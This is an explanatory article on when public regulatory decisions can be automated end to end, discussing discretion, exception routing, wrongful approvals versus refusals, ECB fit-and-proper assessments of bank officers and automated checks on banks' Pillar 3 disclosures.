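# Which regulatory decisions can be fully automated: rule-bound tasks, discretion and human sign-off

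## What it means to automate a regulatory decision from end to end

Public authorities decide very large numbers of individual cases. A licensing office renews a taxi driver's permit, a tax agency works out what a household owes, and a banking supervisor approves a new director. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision that settles what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Favourable decisions grant what the applicant asked for, while adverse decisions refuse, charge or punish.

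A regulatory decision is automated from end to end when a system receives a case, decides it and issues the decision without a person reviewing that case. People still write the rules, test the software and monitor its results. Authorities have automated decisions, partly or fully, for decades. Roehl cites a 1991 account of partly automated social security in Britain and a 2002 account of Dutch systems that processed minor traffic offences and student grants fully automatically. Whether an authority should automate a decision from end to end depends mostly on how much judgement the decision needs and on who suffers when it is wrong.

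### The steps of a decision

Suppose a town licenses market stalls, and a fruit seller applies to renew a permit. Under its rules, the town renews a permit if the seller holds a valid hygiene certificate and has no unpaid fines. The office receives the application and checks that the form is complete. It establishes the facts from the seller's papers or a register. It then applies the rule to those facts and chooses an outcome. Here the outcome is renewal or refusal, but in other cases it might include a sum of money or conditions. The office gives reasons and notifies the seller. If the seller objects, the office hears the challenge, usually through administrative review, in which the authority reconsiders its own decision before any court is involved.

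The middle of this sequence already resembles a computer program. In *From Facts to Decision Data*, Schartum writes it as a conditional in which a legal effect follows if a fact holds. For income tax, some facts establish that a person owes tax at all, and others, such as the exact income, determine the amount. An application for Norwegian citizenship needs only the first kind of fact, because there is just one type of citizenship to grant.

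An authority can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people. In engineering, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They also warned that automation changes the work left to people rather than simply reducing it. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) lists similar options for government. A system may match data from different sources, prepare a summary, show the official the relevant law, recommend a decision or make one.

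Hofmann (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in EU Public Law*, wrote that systems handling every phase of a procedure were still very rare at both European and national level. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, also describes procedures with automated stages of different kinds and at different levels. But officials in a partly automated procedure can have less discretion than the number of steps they still perform suggests. In Hofmann's food safety example, software predicts that a product is dangerous. The official is formally free to decide whether to inspect it, but the legal duty to take relevant facts into account makes the prediction hard to ignore.

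### Four degrees of automation

Researchers divide the range between manual and automatic decisions in several ways. Roehl's 2023 article describes a continuum from software that presents data, through software that suggests a decision, to software that decides with no official involved. Roehl's 2022 chapter in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* identifies six types that differ in how decision authority is arranged. Four degrees of automation are enough here to show where a person must be involved.

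| Degree | A straightforward renewal | A doubtful renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Official decides, with material from the software | Official decides, with material from the software |
| Human sign-off | Software proposes, official approves | Software proposes, official approves or changes the proposal |
| Exception routing | Software decides | Official decides |
| End-to-end automation | Software decides | Software decides |

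Under decision support, the official still has to reach an answer. With human sign-off, the system has already produced one, and a named person must approve it before it takes effect. One worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Human sign-off is also different from legal responsibility. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal legislation, explains in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for them, typically a minister or the head of an agency. The law then treats the computer's decision as that person's own, even if they have never seen the file.

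Exception routing lets the system decide cases that meet every condition and sends the rest to a person. Under the European Union's ETIAS Regulation, which governs travel authorisations for visitors who need no visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its database checks produce no hit. Otherwise, national officials examine the application. Norway's immigration directorate has handled some citizenship and family immigration applications similarly, fully automating only approvals. No official reviews the automatic approvals in these schemes. Exception routing differs from end-to-end automation of the whole caseload in that software never issues a refusal.

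### Discretion: choosing an outcome and judging a standard

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between lawful outcomes, or to judge whether a case meets an open standard such as "good repute". *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) describes an imaginary local rule under which the health authority inspects fruit sellers and, where it finds rotten fruit, picks the best of several responses: closing the shop, imposing a fine or publicising the matter in the local newspaper. The rule does not define "rotten", so an inspector holding a soft, spotted peach must judge it against an open standard. If the inspector decides that the peach is rotten, he or she must then choose between the three outcomes.

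Statutes usually signal discretion in their wording. The Commonwealth Ombudsman points to the word "may", lists of options, and standards such as "fit and proper person" or "public interest". Under such provisions, the official decides how much weight each fact deserves, so the facts alone do not settle the result. OPC's examples of discretion include deciding whether to open an investigation and whether somebody has made reasonable efforts. A banking supervisor's fit and proper assessment, which checks whether a person is suitable to help run a bank, is also discretionary.

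Administrative lawyers object that automating such decisions is a "fettering of discretion", because the authority binds itself to a rigid formula when Parliament told it to consider each case on its merits. Australia's Administrative Review Council concluded in 2004 that systems which make decisions, rather than help officials make them, generally suit only non-discretionary matters. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still relies on that view in its guidance, but acknowledges that the courts have not clearly settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. It advises agencies not to automate discretion until they have independent legal advice. Some legislatures, including Germany's, have put limits of this kind into statute.

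Covilla is more permissive, arguing that part of what officials do under the name of discretion is spotting patterns and making predictions, which machine learning can also do. The examples are choosing the areas in which to inspect fruit vendors and allocating staff in a transport system. The conclusion seems stronger than these examples justify, because both concern how an authority deploys its own people rather than what a particular seller may lawfully do.

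Automating a discretionary decision still leaves someone exercising discretion. Ferrari Zumbini argues in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that this happens earlier, when the software is designed. For example, a doctor or official who ranks patients on a hospital waiting list one at a time can weigh age against severity differently from case to case. With a program, someone has to fix the weights in advance for all future patients. The results will be more uniform, but the person who fixed the weights had no particular patient in view, and may have been a technician who did not realise that this was a policy choice.

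### When the facts themselves need judgement

The natural candidates for end-to-end automation are box-checking processes, in which the answers to a fixed list of factual yes-or-no questions determine the outcome. These processes are hard to identify because a condition that looks like a plain fact can require a good deal of interpretation.

Schartum's example is a legal condition that a person must "support a child". There is hardly any doubt that a parent living with a natural child under 18 meets it. It is harder to decide whether a surviving stepfather supports a 17-year-old from an earlier relationship who lives in his household, and whether the answer changes if the child earns money or is rarely at home more than twice a week. An official working by hand can leave the point open, look at the rest of the file and come back to it, but a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot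 record "do not know". Exception routing can supply this third answer, but only if the designers foresaw the doubt and gave the form a way to record it.

Sometimes a form leaves no room for an argument that the law allows. Schartum supposes an age limit of 18 where the background documents to the statute suggest that certain disabled 18-year-olds might, in rare cases, count as younger children. If the system has only one box for "child under 18", there is no way to enter that argument. The software has then narrowed the law without legislative approval.

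Even a speed limit leaves choices to the programmer who automates its enforcement. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti ran an experiment in which 52 programmers did this task. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Robohub, a robotics news site, drew the lesson that even simple rules of this kind need unexpected consideration. Although the speed and the limit are both numbers, the programmer must decide whether a fraction over the limit counts, and whether a driver who drops below it for two seconds and then speeds up again has committed one violation or two.

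A past judgement can also become a fact that later decisions use. Deciding whether an applicant qualifies for citizenship may take real work, but once the immigration authority has decided, another agency can look up whether the person is a citizen. Schartum regards such results of earlier decisions as more stable than the facts that fed into them. The same applies to a bank officer who moves to a new post of the same rank, a case that the World Bank has proposed for automation. The supervisor has already judged the officer once, so whether the officer holds a current approval has a yes-or-no answer. Whether the old judgement fits the new post is a separate question. Schartum's condition for reusing a fact is that it has the same meaning in both laws, and "income" may mean different things in a tax statute and a benefits statute.

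### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A mistaken decision on an application is either a wrongful approval of someone who does not qualify or a wrongful refusal of someone who does. If the town renews the permit of a fruit seller with a forged hygiene certificate, the seller benefits and customers may fall ill. If it refuses a seller whose certificate is genuine, the seller loses a livelihood and customers lose a place to buy fruit. A mistaken fine or tax demand is like a wrongful refusal in that it first harms the person who receives it.

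The errors also come to light in different ways. A seller who is refused a permit has a reason to object, so appeals will expose some wrongful refusals, at least among people with the time and confidence to appeal. Hardly anyone appeals against a permit they wanted, so a wrongful approval can stay hidden until it causes harm or somebody audits a sample of past approvals. An authority that judges its software by the number of complaints will miss almost all wrongful approvals.

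Exception routing, as ETIAS uses it, prevents the software from refusing anyone on its own but does not reduce wrongful approvals. That seems reasonable for a market stall permit, because the town can inspect the stall the following week and withdraw the permit. It is much less suitable where an unqualified applicant could do serious harm before anyone notices.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, to whom, and how easily the authority can undo it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly asks for more scrutiny of decisions that could seriously harm people than of those whose effects are short-lived and easy to reverse, and for a plan, made in advance, to correct errors in the more serious cases. Volume also increases the potential harm. OPC lists a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. A wrong line of code gets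 every file it applies to wrong until someone finds it, whereas a careless clerk gets only some files wrong.

### Fixed-rule software and language models

"Automated" covers different kinds of software. Fixed-rule software follows instructions people wrote in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Fixed-rule software produces the same result whenever the inputs and the version of the rules are the same, and a lawyer with enough time can trace which condition led to a refusal. Its mistakes tend to be systematic. If the programmer misread the statute, everyone in the same position gets the same wrong answer, but one correction to the rule stops the error from recurring.

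However, fixed-rule software needs its facts in a prescribed form, and much of what reaches a regulator is prose. A fruit seller may write, "I paid the fine in March, but at the old office, and they lost the receipt." A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can read that letter, pick out the claim about the fine and draft a reply. Covilla recommends using such models to help officials with preliminary drafts and the routine parts of a decision.

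Decisions become less predictable when the authority uses a system that learns from data. Ferrari Zumbini explains that a traditional decision is deductive: the official starts from a rule, examines the facts and reaches a conclusion by steps that anyone can follow. With a system that learns from data, nobody knows in advance how it will reach a particular decision, and the authority has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. A language model may handle a thousand letters correctly and then misread one that looks no harder than the others, or state fluently that a receipt exists when it does not. Reading the program's code will not show which letters it will get wrong, so the authority has to test the model on many cases, keep testing it in use and look for patterns in the results. Ferrari Zumbini points to the Dutch child benefits affair, in which an algorithm unfairly flagged thousands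 of people for fraud, and the disproportionate effect on foreigners showed only in the overall pattern.

An authority can also combine the two, so that a language model extracts the facts from a document and fixed-rule software applies the law to them. This keeps the legal rule open to inspection but moves the unpredictable part of the process to fact-finding, where Schartum's problem returns. The model turns the seller's letter into "fine paid: yes", and the software receives only the "yes", without the information about the lost receipt.

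## Approving a bank officer's move to another post

In some countries, a bank needs the banking supervisor's approval to move a branch director from one town to another. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a paper for the World Bank by Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), uses this lateral reassignment, a move to a post of the same rank, as its main example of a decision that AI could handle from start to finish. The director has already been approved once, and the second approval is usually simplified, with no interview or test of knowledge. The paper treats the remaining work as mostly box-checking.

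### The World Bank proposal

A shortage of staff prompted the proposal. Supervisors try to concentrate on each bank's riskiest activities, but collecting, validating and cross-checking data takes much of their time. Dohotaru and colleagues expect processes that involve limited discretion and consist largely of box-checking to be fully automated first. They mention reassignments and checks on whether banks publish what the law requires. People would still carry out on-site inspections and resolution plans, under which an authority restructures or winds up a failing bank, although more complex procedures might also be automated in the long term.

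The paper calls this "strictly the vision of the authors" and states that nobody had implemented and tested such a system. It therefore has no error rates for automated reassignments and no comparison with human officials. It also doesn't list the boxes that an official ticks when approving a reassignment, and the case for automation depends heavily on what those boxes are.

The paper links full automation to autonomous AI agents, programs that can learn, remember and make decisions. If approving a reassignment only means checking boxes, though, fixed-rule software would be enough. An agent would be useful when the answers have to be found in CVs, letters and court papers, but in those cases somebody has to interpret the answers.

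Dohotaru and colleagues also give a reason to automate besides saving time. An authority may prefer an algorithm that makes occasional, fixable errors to a process that is highly vulnerable to corruption, since a corruption case could severely damage its reputation. This might apply to reassignments. An official who can hold up a routine transfer for two months can ask for money to release it, and automating the approval would remove that opportunity.

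A lot depends on whether the errors really can be fixed. If the software wrongly blocks a transfer, the bank will complain and an official can correct it within days. If it wrongly approves a director who is under investigation for fraud, the director may sign many bad loans before anyone notices. Officials can also wrongly approve applicants in return for bribes. A fair comparison would count wrongful approvals under both systems, but the paper has no figures for either.

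Automation could also shift corruption to the people who maintain the sanctions register, set the thresholds and handle the files that the software cannot decide. If a clerk can divert any file to the slow queue without giving a reason, a bank may pay the clerk not to. The supervisor could reduce this risk by logging every manual change and assigning the diverted files to officials at random. Where bribery is common, reducing corruption is therefore a reasonable argument for automation, but only with safeguards like these.

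### What can change when a branch director moves

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is a useful test of the proposal because it publishes its criteria and a good deal about its caseload. The match is imperfect because the ECB mostly assesses board members rather than branch directors. But its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) includes changes of role, renewals and new facts among the situations that can lead to an assessment, so the ECB has to decide how far it can still rely on an earlier approval.

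*Decision (EU) 2017/935 of the European Central Bank* (2016) sets out five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, time commitment, and collective suitability. A move to another branch affects each of them differently.

**Experience.** The person must have enough knowledge and skill for the job. Suppose a director has spent eight years running a branch with eight staff that mostly takes deposits and makes car loans, and is moving to one with sixty staff that lends to exporters. The two posts may have the same rank on the bank's organisation chart, but the second is harder. Software can compare the size of the branches, but it takes judgement to decide whether the director's years at the first are enough preparation for the second.

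**Reputation.** A move does not change an officer's reputation, but since the last assessment a prosecutor may have brought charges or another regulator may have imposed a fine. The ECB does not apply the principle of proportionality to reputation, so it does not accept a worse reputation for a post at a small bank.

**Conflicts of interest** depend more on the place than any other criterion does. A director with no ties to the old branch's customers may have a brother who borrows from the new branch, or a spouse who values houses for its mortgages. The old approval does not cover either tie, because neither was relevant to the old branch.

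Running a larger branch takes more time, which matters if the director also sits on the board of a family firm. Most moves between similar branches will barely change the time required.

Collective suitability means that the members of the management body together know enough to run the bank. A branch director who is not a member does not affect this, so the criterion does not apply to most lateral moves.

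The earlier approval is therefore not enough to decide the new application, even when the move is lateral. The supervisor also needs to know whether anything relevant has changed since then, and registers record only some changes.

### How often the ECB finds a problem

Banks notified the ECB of 1,672 individual fit and proper procedures in 2025, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision (2026). About 92% concerned members of management bodies. Only 0.7%, or roughly a dozen, concerned "third-country branch managers" (a third country is one outside the European Union).

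Supervisors had concerns about at least one of the five criteria in 40.85% of assessments. The most common concerns were about time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest, the three criteria that a change of branch can affect. However, only 9.15% of decisions contained ancillary provisions (conditions, obligations or recommendations attached to the approval), down from 14.5% in 2024. The ECB imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations. An obligation might require a new director to take a course in risk management.

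These figures are evidence against treating suitability as a checklist, because in most of the cases that raised a concern, supervisors evidently decided that it did not call for a formal provision. Software that referred every file with a concern to a person would refer two files in five, if it could detect the concerns at all. But the figures cover first appointments to the boards of large banks as well as renewals, and the rate for branch directors who move to a similar post could be much lower. A national supervisor considering automation would have to count the concerns in its own reassignment files.

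Formal refusals understate how often candidates fail. When the ECB has serious doubts, it may signal that it intends to refuse, and banks then tend to withdraw the application. This happened 30 times in 2025. A program trained only on past decisions could miss these cases because they ended without a decision.

The average assessment, from the bank's notification to the ECB's decision, took 109 days in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 113 in 2025. European guidelines allow four months. *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (Buch and Donnery, 2025), by the chair and a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, credited the drop in 2024 to digital tools and a simpler decision-making procedure. It is hard to say how much time the tools save, because the rise in 2025 more than reversed that drop and the mix of cases changed in 2024, when Italy took most of its renewals out of the system.

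One of these tools is Heimdall, a decision-support system that the ECB launched in 2022. Reuters reported that it analyses the documents banks submit about candidates, using a language-processing model that follows pre-defined rules. Elizabeth McCaul, then an ECB supervisor, said that it spared supervisors time-consuming manual work and let them focus their judgement on the most critical aspects of each candidate.

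The ECB is also refining its questionnaire for people it has assessed before, so that supervisors can concentrate on what has changed since the previous decision, according to Buch and Donnery. About one in ten assessments in 2024 and 2025 concerned a board member being reappointed to the same position. This is probably the most useful idea for reassignments too, because a form that asks only about changes is shorter and more of its questions have yes-or-no answers.

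Standard forms would also help, because software has less to interpret when every bank supplies the same facts in the same order. PwC Legal reported that the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU supervisors, published draft standards in February 2026 for the minimum contents of suitability questionnaires and CVs.

### Which approvals senior managers may sign

The ECB has already had to separate routine suitability ("fit and proper") decisions from difficult ones, in order to decide which people should sign them. In the ordinary procedure, the Supervisory Board proposes a draft, which is adopted unless the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, objects. The ECB found this too cumbersome for the large number of suitability decisions, so in 2016 it let senior managers, called heads of work units, adopt the simpler ones jointly. Requiring managers to act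 jointly also provides modest protection against bribery without software.

The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2021/1438 of the European Central Bank* (2021) rewrote the conditions and added branch managers to the people they cover. The list of legal instruments that the ECB adopted in 2025 contains no further amendment. Under the 2021 text, a decision must go to the Supervisory Board and Governing Council if any of the following applies:

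- The bank is the top entity of its group in the participating countries, the group's largest bank by assets, or a significant bank outside any such group.
- The decision is negative. This covers refusals and also approvals with conditions, unless the conditions secure compliance with the law and the parties have agreed them in writing, or they merely restate or ask for information about existing requirements.
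- The person faces criminal proceedings, has a conviction, or has been the subject of an investigation or penalty under financial services law, unless the matter does not affect their reputation.
- The assessment is complex or the matter is sensitive, for instance because the decision would set a precedent or might attract bad publicity.

Senior managers sign the decision, even if the case would otherwise go higher, when a bank reappoints someone to the same position, provided the ECB did not object last time and no material new facts have emerged. This rule does not cover a branch director who moves to another branch, because the position is different.

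This closely resembles exception routing, except that the simple cases go to a manager instead of a computer. Programming the four conditions would not be enough to automate the managers' approvals, because the conditions determine who takes the decision, and the managers' staff must still assess the candidate against the five criteria. Some of the conditions also depend on that assessment, since nobody knows whether a decision will be negative until somebody has looked at the file.

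A sensible reform in 2021 made the third condition harder to automate. Under the 2016 text, any conviction, current prosecution or regulatory investigation sent the file to the most senior level, a rule that software with complete records could have applied. Since 2021, someone has had to use judgement in considering the nature of the charge, the severity of the penalty and the time that has passed, which must be at least five years since a sanction. This is fairer to a banker who, for example, paid a small fine in 2009.

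An automated system would do better with the older, blunter version, in which any entry sends the file to an official. Some officials would then spend ten minutes on an irrelevant fine, but that seems reasonable if it means software never decides whether a conviction matters. Under the 2016 text, files also went to a higher level when insufficient information required it. The ECB dropped this as a separate ground in 2021, but a designer of exception routing should keep it, since software may otherwise treat missing information as favourable.

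### Faster approvals with a person still involved

Senior managers adopted 1,395 of the ECB's 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025, and the ECB is widening their powers. *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank* (2026) lets them approve mergers, divisions and acquisitions of material holdings that have limited effects on a bank's capital, liquidity and governance. It again excludes refusals and complex or sensitive cases from these powers.

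The ECB has gone further in automating decisions on reductions of banks' capital. When a bank buys back its own shares, its capital falls, so the supervisor checks that enough remains to absorb losses. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes a fast track for low-risk requests. The bank fills in a standard template, software helps extract the figures, and IT tools generate a draft decision, which supervisors review before it becomes final. According to Buch and Donnery, only adequately capitalised banks with prudent plans qualify, and buybacks that are large relative to a bank's capital buffers get a deeper review.

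Donnery and Amis (2026), in *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, reported that about 80% of applications for capital reductions in the first four months of 2026 qualified and that the ECB processed those in less than a week. Such approvals used to take several months. Both writers work for the ECB, but the change is so large that the process is almost certainly faster.

The ECB eliminated most of the delay in capital approvals while keeping human review, which weakens the case for removing the official from a reassignment decision. That delay evidently came from collecting information, drafting documents and passing them between offices. If a reassignment takes 60 days and the official spends an hour on it, removing the official saves an hour, while removing the queues might save 55 days. End-to-end automation would help a supervisor with tens of thousands of transfers and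 very few staff more, which is closer to the situation that worries Dohotaru and colleagues.

Capital requests are also easier to sort than people, because a supervisor can compare a bank's capital after a buyback with a requirement but has no similar number for a director's independence from local borrowers. The ECB has so far been more cautious with people. Donnery and Amis say only that supervisors could in future reuse information about those they have already assessed instead of requesting it again.

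### Abolishing the check instead

If an approval is only a formality, a legislature can abolish it, which saves more work than automating it. Italy did this for most renewals by excluding reappointments from fit and proper assessments unless material new facts have emerged. The number of procedures that banks notified to the ECB fell from 2,573 in 2023 to 1,557 in 2024, and the ECB attributes the decrease mainly to the Italian change.

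Abolishing the approval also removes the opportunity to demand a bribe for it. A milder alternative is to treat silence as approval, as the ECB did in 2025 for 128 operations such as the opening of branches. Before a supervisor pays for software to approve transfers, it should find out how often its officials have refused one or attached a condition. If they have done neither for several years, the supervisor should explain why it still requires approval.

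However, the Italian approach works only if new facts reach the supervisor. Banks have a legal duty to report them. The ECB's *Fit and proper* (2026), a notice about its online portal, says banks must immediately report any new fact that may materially affect a person's suitability. Under EU guidelines that Better Regulation reproduces, banks should also continuously monitor the reputation, integrity and skills of key staff, and reassess staff if, for example, there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering.

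Banks are not always the first to report new facts about a manager's suitability. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*, the ECB reassessed 17 managers across the euro area in 2021 because of new facts. Banks had notified the supervisor in only five cases. In the other 12, the ECB or a national authority learned of the facts in some other way. Eight of the 17 resigned before the procedure ended, which suggests that at least some of the facts were serious.

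Seventeen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some banks may have been about to report when the supervisor found out. Even so, an automated system should not approve a transfer just because the bank has ticked "no new facts". The system needs to check sources that the bank does not control, because the bank wants the transfer and may not know about the problem or may prefer not to mention it.

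A supervisor can run such searches without waiting for a transfer, by matching all approved officers against the sanctions register every night. This would catch a new fine sooner than an approval every few years. A transfer does move the officer to a different branch, with other customers and perhaps a larger loan book. A country could therefore drop the approval, monitor reputations continuously, and ask banks to notify transfers so that the supervisor can consider questions specific to the new branch.

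### Contesting a refusal

A bank that disagrees with an ECB refusal can ask for an internal review. The Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, hears the bank and gives an opinion to the Supervisory Board. It may propose that the ECB replace the decision with an identical, amended or new one, or withdraw it. The EU courts can also review the ECB's decisions.

According to the ECB, the Board of Review gave five opinions in 2025, none of them on a fit and proper decision. In all five, it proposed keeping the content of the original decision. Of its 44 opinions since 2014, it proposed identical content in 24, amendments or better reasoning in ten, and setting the decision aside in two. It found the request inadmissible in the other eight. The review sometimes leads to changes, but banks rarely use it, given that the ECB takes some 2,500 supervisory decisions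 a year.

In suitability cases, the conversation before the decision probably matters more. The 30 withdrawals in 2025 came after supervisors had explained their doubts. A bank that hears those doubts can supply a missing document, agree to a condition or propose another candidate, and the officer avoids a formal refusal on their record. Software that issued refusals would cut this conversation short, and the officer, who also has rights, would have to challenge a refusal that a phone call might have prevented. This is a strong reason to let software approve transfers but leave every possible refusal to a person.

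### One reassignment, step by step

Suppose a country requires approval for branch directors, and its supervisor decides to automate the simplest transfers. Marta has run a bank's coastal branch for four years, and the bank wants to move her to an inland one. The checklist below is illustrative, and a real supervisor would have to choose its own thresholds.

| Check | Source of the answer | Software continues only if |
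|---|---|---|
| Existing approval | Supervisor's register | Marta holds a current approval, without conditions, for this rank at this bank |
| New branch | Bank's regular reports to the supervisor | It offers the same services and is at most 50% larger by staff and by loans |
| Record since last approval | Criminal records, sanctions register, supervisor's case files | There is no entry of any kind |
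| Local interests | Marta's declaration, company register, loan data | No relative or business partner works for, supplies or borrows from the branch |
| Other commitments | Marta's declaration, company register | She has taken on no new outside posts |
| Completeness | All of the above | Every answer is present and the sources agree |

If Marta passes all six checks, the software approves the transfer and notifies the bank. If she fails one, or if an answer is missing, the software sends the file to an official with a note of the reason, rather than refusing the transfer.

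Marta's existing approval is valid, and the inland branch has 14 staff, compared with 11 at her old one. Her record is clean and she has no outside posts. But she has declared that her brother owns a building firm, and the loan data show that the firm borrows from the inland branch. The software sends the file to an official, who calls the bank and approves the transfer on condition that head office handles the firm's loans. If her brother had been a dentist with no loan from the branch, she would have received approval for the transfer within seconds.

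The local interests check is the weakest of the six. A company register shows who owns a firm, but not that the owner is Marta's brother. A friendship would be even harder to detect. If she had left her brother out of her declaration, the software would probably have approved her move. A busy official might have too, although one who knew the town could have noticed the surname.

Records may also be updated late. If inspectors find cash missing at the coastal branch on Monday but don't enter it in the case file until Friday, an application that arrives on Wednesday will pass. The two events can be linked, because a bank may move a director when something has gone wrong at the old branch. The supervisor should therefore treat any open inspection there as an exception, even before the inspectors have reported. It should also keep checking the registers after approval, so that a later entry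 alerts an official who can reopen the case.

Before letting the software approve anyone, the supervisor could run the checklist on several years of past transfers and compare the results with what officials decided. If the officials had concerns about directors who pass all six checks, the supervisor can find the missing question in their notes. If they had no concerns in a thousand such files, the software is probably safe to use for these transfers, and the supervisor could reasonably ask the legislature to replace the approval with a notification.

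## Checking what banks disclose to the public

Banks have to publish figures and explanations about their capital and risks so that investors and customers can judge how safe the banks are. Checking that banks publish this information is the World Bank paper's other example of a process that supervisors could automate from end to end. Dohotaru and colleagues say that authorities currently skip this check for lack of staff, and that the work is slow but simple enough for people with little supervisory experience.

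Where nobody checks banks' disclosures today, even mediocre software would find gaps in them. But a bank that already publishes everything correctly gains nothing from the check, and a mistaken accusation could harm it.

Suppose a bank must publish its leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total exposures, and explain how it manages the risk of excessive leverage. A supervisor can usually use software to check that the bank published both, that it did so on time, and that the ratio matches the one in its confidential reports. A person has to judge whether the explanation is adequate and not misleading, because adequacy is an open standard.

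### Is the item there?

Bankers call these publications Pillar 3 disclosures, after the third part of the international Basel rules. In January 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA) opened a central website for them, the Pillar 3 data hub, where users can compare banks and download their data in bulk (EBA, 2026). All banks except small and simple ones must submit a PDF report and a set of data files in which every figure has a machine-readable label.

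The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/722* (2026) requires the hub to check the format of each submission automatically, reject files that do not comply and notify the bank, which must resubmit them without undue delay. The hub therefore makes an adverse decision with no human involved. This seems acceptable because the bank learns the reason at once and can usually correct a file name or remove a password within minutes.

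The hub mainly checks format, so a report with the wrong leverage ratio passes if it is formatted correctly. According to the EBA's *Final Draft Implementing Technical Standards on IT solutions for public disclosures* (2025), the authority does not validate the figures or the text, because the bank remains responsible for their accuracy.

To find a missing table, software has to compare what the bank sent with what the law requires of that bank. On its *Pillar 3 data hub* page, the EBA tells banks to mark every standard table in a data file as "true" if they are submitting it and "false" if they are not. "False" can mean that the bank does not have to publish the table or that it has nothing to report. The EBA also lists the tables it requires from seven types of bank, which differ by size and stock exchange listing. A short program could compare a bank's file with this list and pick out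 the tables that the bank marked "false" but would normally have to publish, although the bank may have nothing to report in some of them.

Banks may omit information that is immaterial, proprietary or confidential. According to the EBA's *Pillar 3 Data Hub User Guide* (2026), they must explain each omission in a dedicated template. Software can check that the explanation exists, but an official has to decide whether it justifies the omission. For example, a bank that has repossessed two flats can reasonably leave out its table on repossessed property, but a bank of the same size that has repossessed four hundred probably cannot.

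### Is it on time?

Software cannot always determine whether a bank has reported late, because the law does not always set a fixed deadline. Banks must submit their reports to the hub on the day they publish their financial statements, or as soon as possible afterwards. The EBA has set no final deadline, but it expects annual reports for December by the end of June and quarterly reports within four months. If an annual report arrives on 3 July, software can establish that it missed the expected date, but not whether the bank could have sent it sooner.

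National supervisors can set their own deadlines, so that software only has to check whether each bank reported on time. A bank will sometimes miss a deadline because its computers failed on the last day, but it can explain this to an official afterwards. The software should use the date the bank submitted the report rather than the date it was published, because technical problems at the hub can delay publication.

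### Do the numbers agree?

A validation rule is a formula that the figures in a filing must satisfy, such as a requirement that the parts of a total add up to it. The EBA defines such rules for the reports that banks send to their supervisors. It also publishes a mapping tool that links banks' public disclosures to the figures they report confidentially. A supervisor could use the tool to automatically compare the published leverage ratio with the reported one.

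Even a program that only compares two numbers has to allow for rounding. In an example on the EBA's page, a bank with an amount of $11,985,132 may report it in full or round it to $11,985,000 or $12,000,000. A program that required an exact match would flag both rounded figures, although the rules allow them. Banks have to state how precise their figures are, so a better program would use the stated precision when comparing them.

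The validation rules are sometimes wrong. The EBA (2026) reviews them every quarter and switches off those that are inaccurate or cause IT problems. In June 2026, it reminded national authorities not to formally validate data against rules it had switched off. According to its *Validation rules packages* page, the EBA also republished a package in April because two rules differed between its files and its database. After its launch, the data hub also converted some amounts into euros incorrectly, and the EBA corrected the figures in February.

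A mismatch can come from a mistake by the bank or the authority. It can also occur without any mistake, for example if a bank revised one figure after an audit and has not yet updated the other.

### Letting the authority prepare the disclosure

The EBA plans to avoid most of these checks for about 2,300 small and non-complex institutions (SNCIs) by preparing their disclosures itself. Its *Discussion Paper on Pillar 3 Data Hub process to SNCIs* (2026) proposes calculating the disclosures from reports that these banks already send to their supervisors. The EBA planned the first publication for the last quarter of 2026, with a single table of key figures. The great majority of SNCIs are not listed on a stock exchange, so they currently have to disclose only this table.

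The calculations are simple. Many formulas copy a number from one table to another, and others subtract a fixed percentage. When a bank submits its supervisory report, it also signs off the figures that the EBA will publish, so human approval comes before the calculation. If the bank later corrects its report, the hub updates the public figure automatically. A bank that finds a mistake in the published figures can ask the EBA's helpdesk to correct it.

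The plan leaves exceptions to people. For example, only the bank can decide to withhold information because it is confidential, and it must tell the EBA at least a month before publication and give its reasons. The EBA would then deal with the bank individually.

If the authority publishes the table itself, on a date it has chosen and with figures from the bank's own reports, it has little need to check whether the table is present, on time and consistent with those reports. But if a bank reports a wrong number to its supervisor, the hub will publish the same wrong number, and comparing the public and confidential figures will no longer reveal the error. The EBA proposes to reduce this risk by waiting until the end of September to publish the figures of unlisted banks, when most audits are over and corrections are less common.

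The EBA must report by July 2027 on whether it could do something similar for larger banks. Many respondents to its 2023 discussion paper preferred to let these banks keep submitting their own reports.

### Is the explanation adequate?

Much of what larger banks disclose is prose, which the EBA cannot calculate. A bank might write that it "monitors leverage regularly and takes appropriate action". This text is included, on time and consistent with every figure in the report, but an investor learns almost nothing from it. Somebody has to decide how much detail is enough for a bank of that size. Deciding whether a text is misleading is even harder, because every sentence may be true while an important fact is missing.

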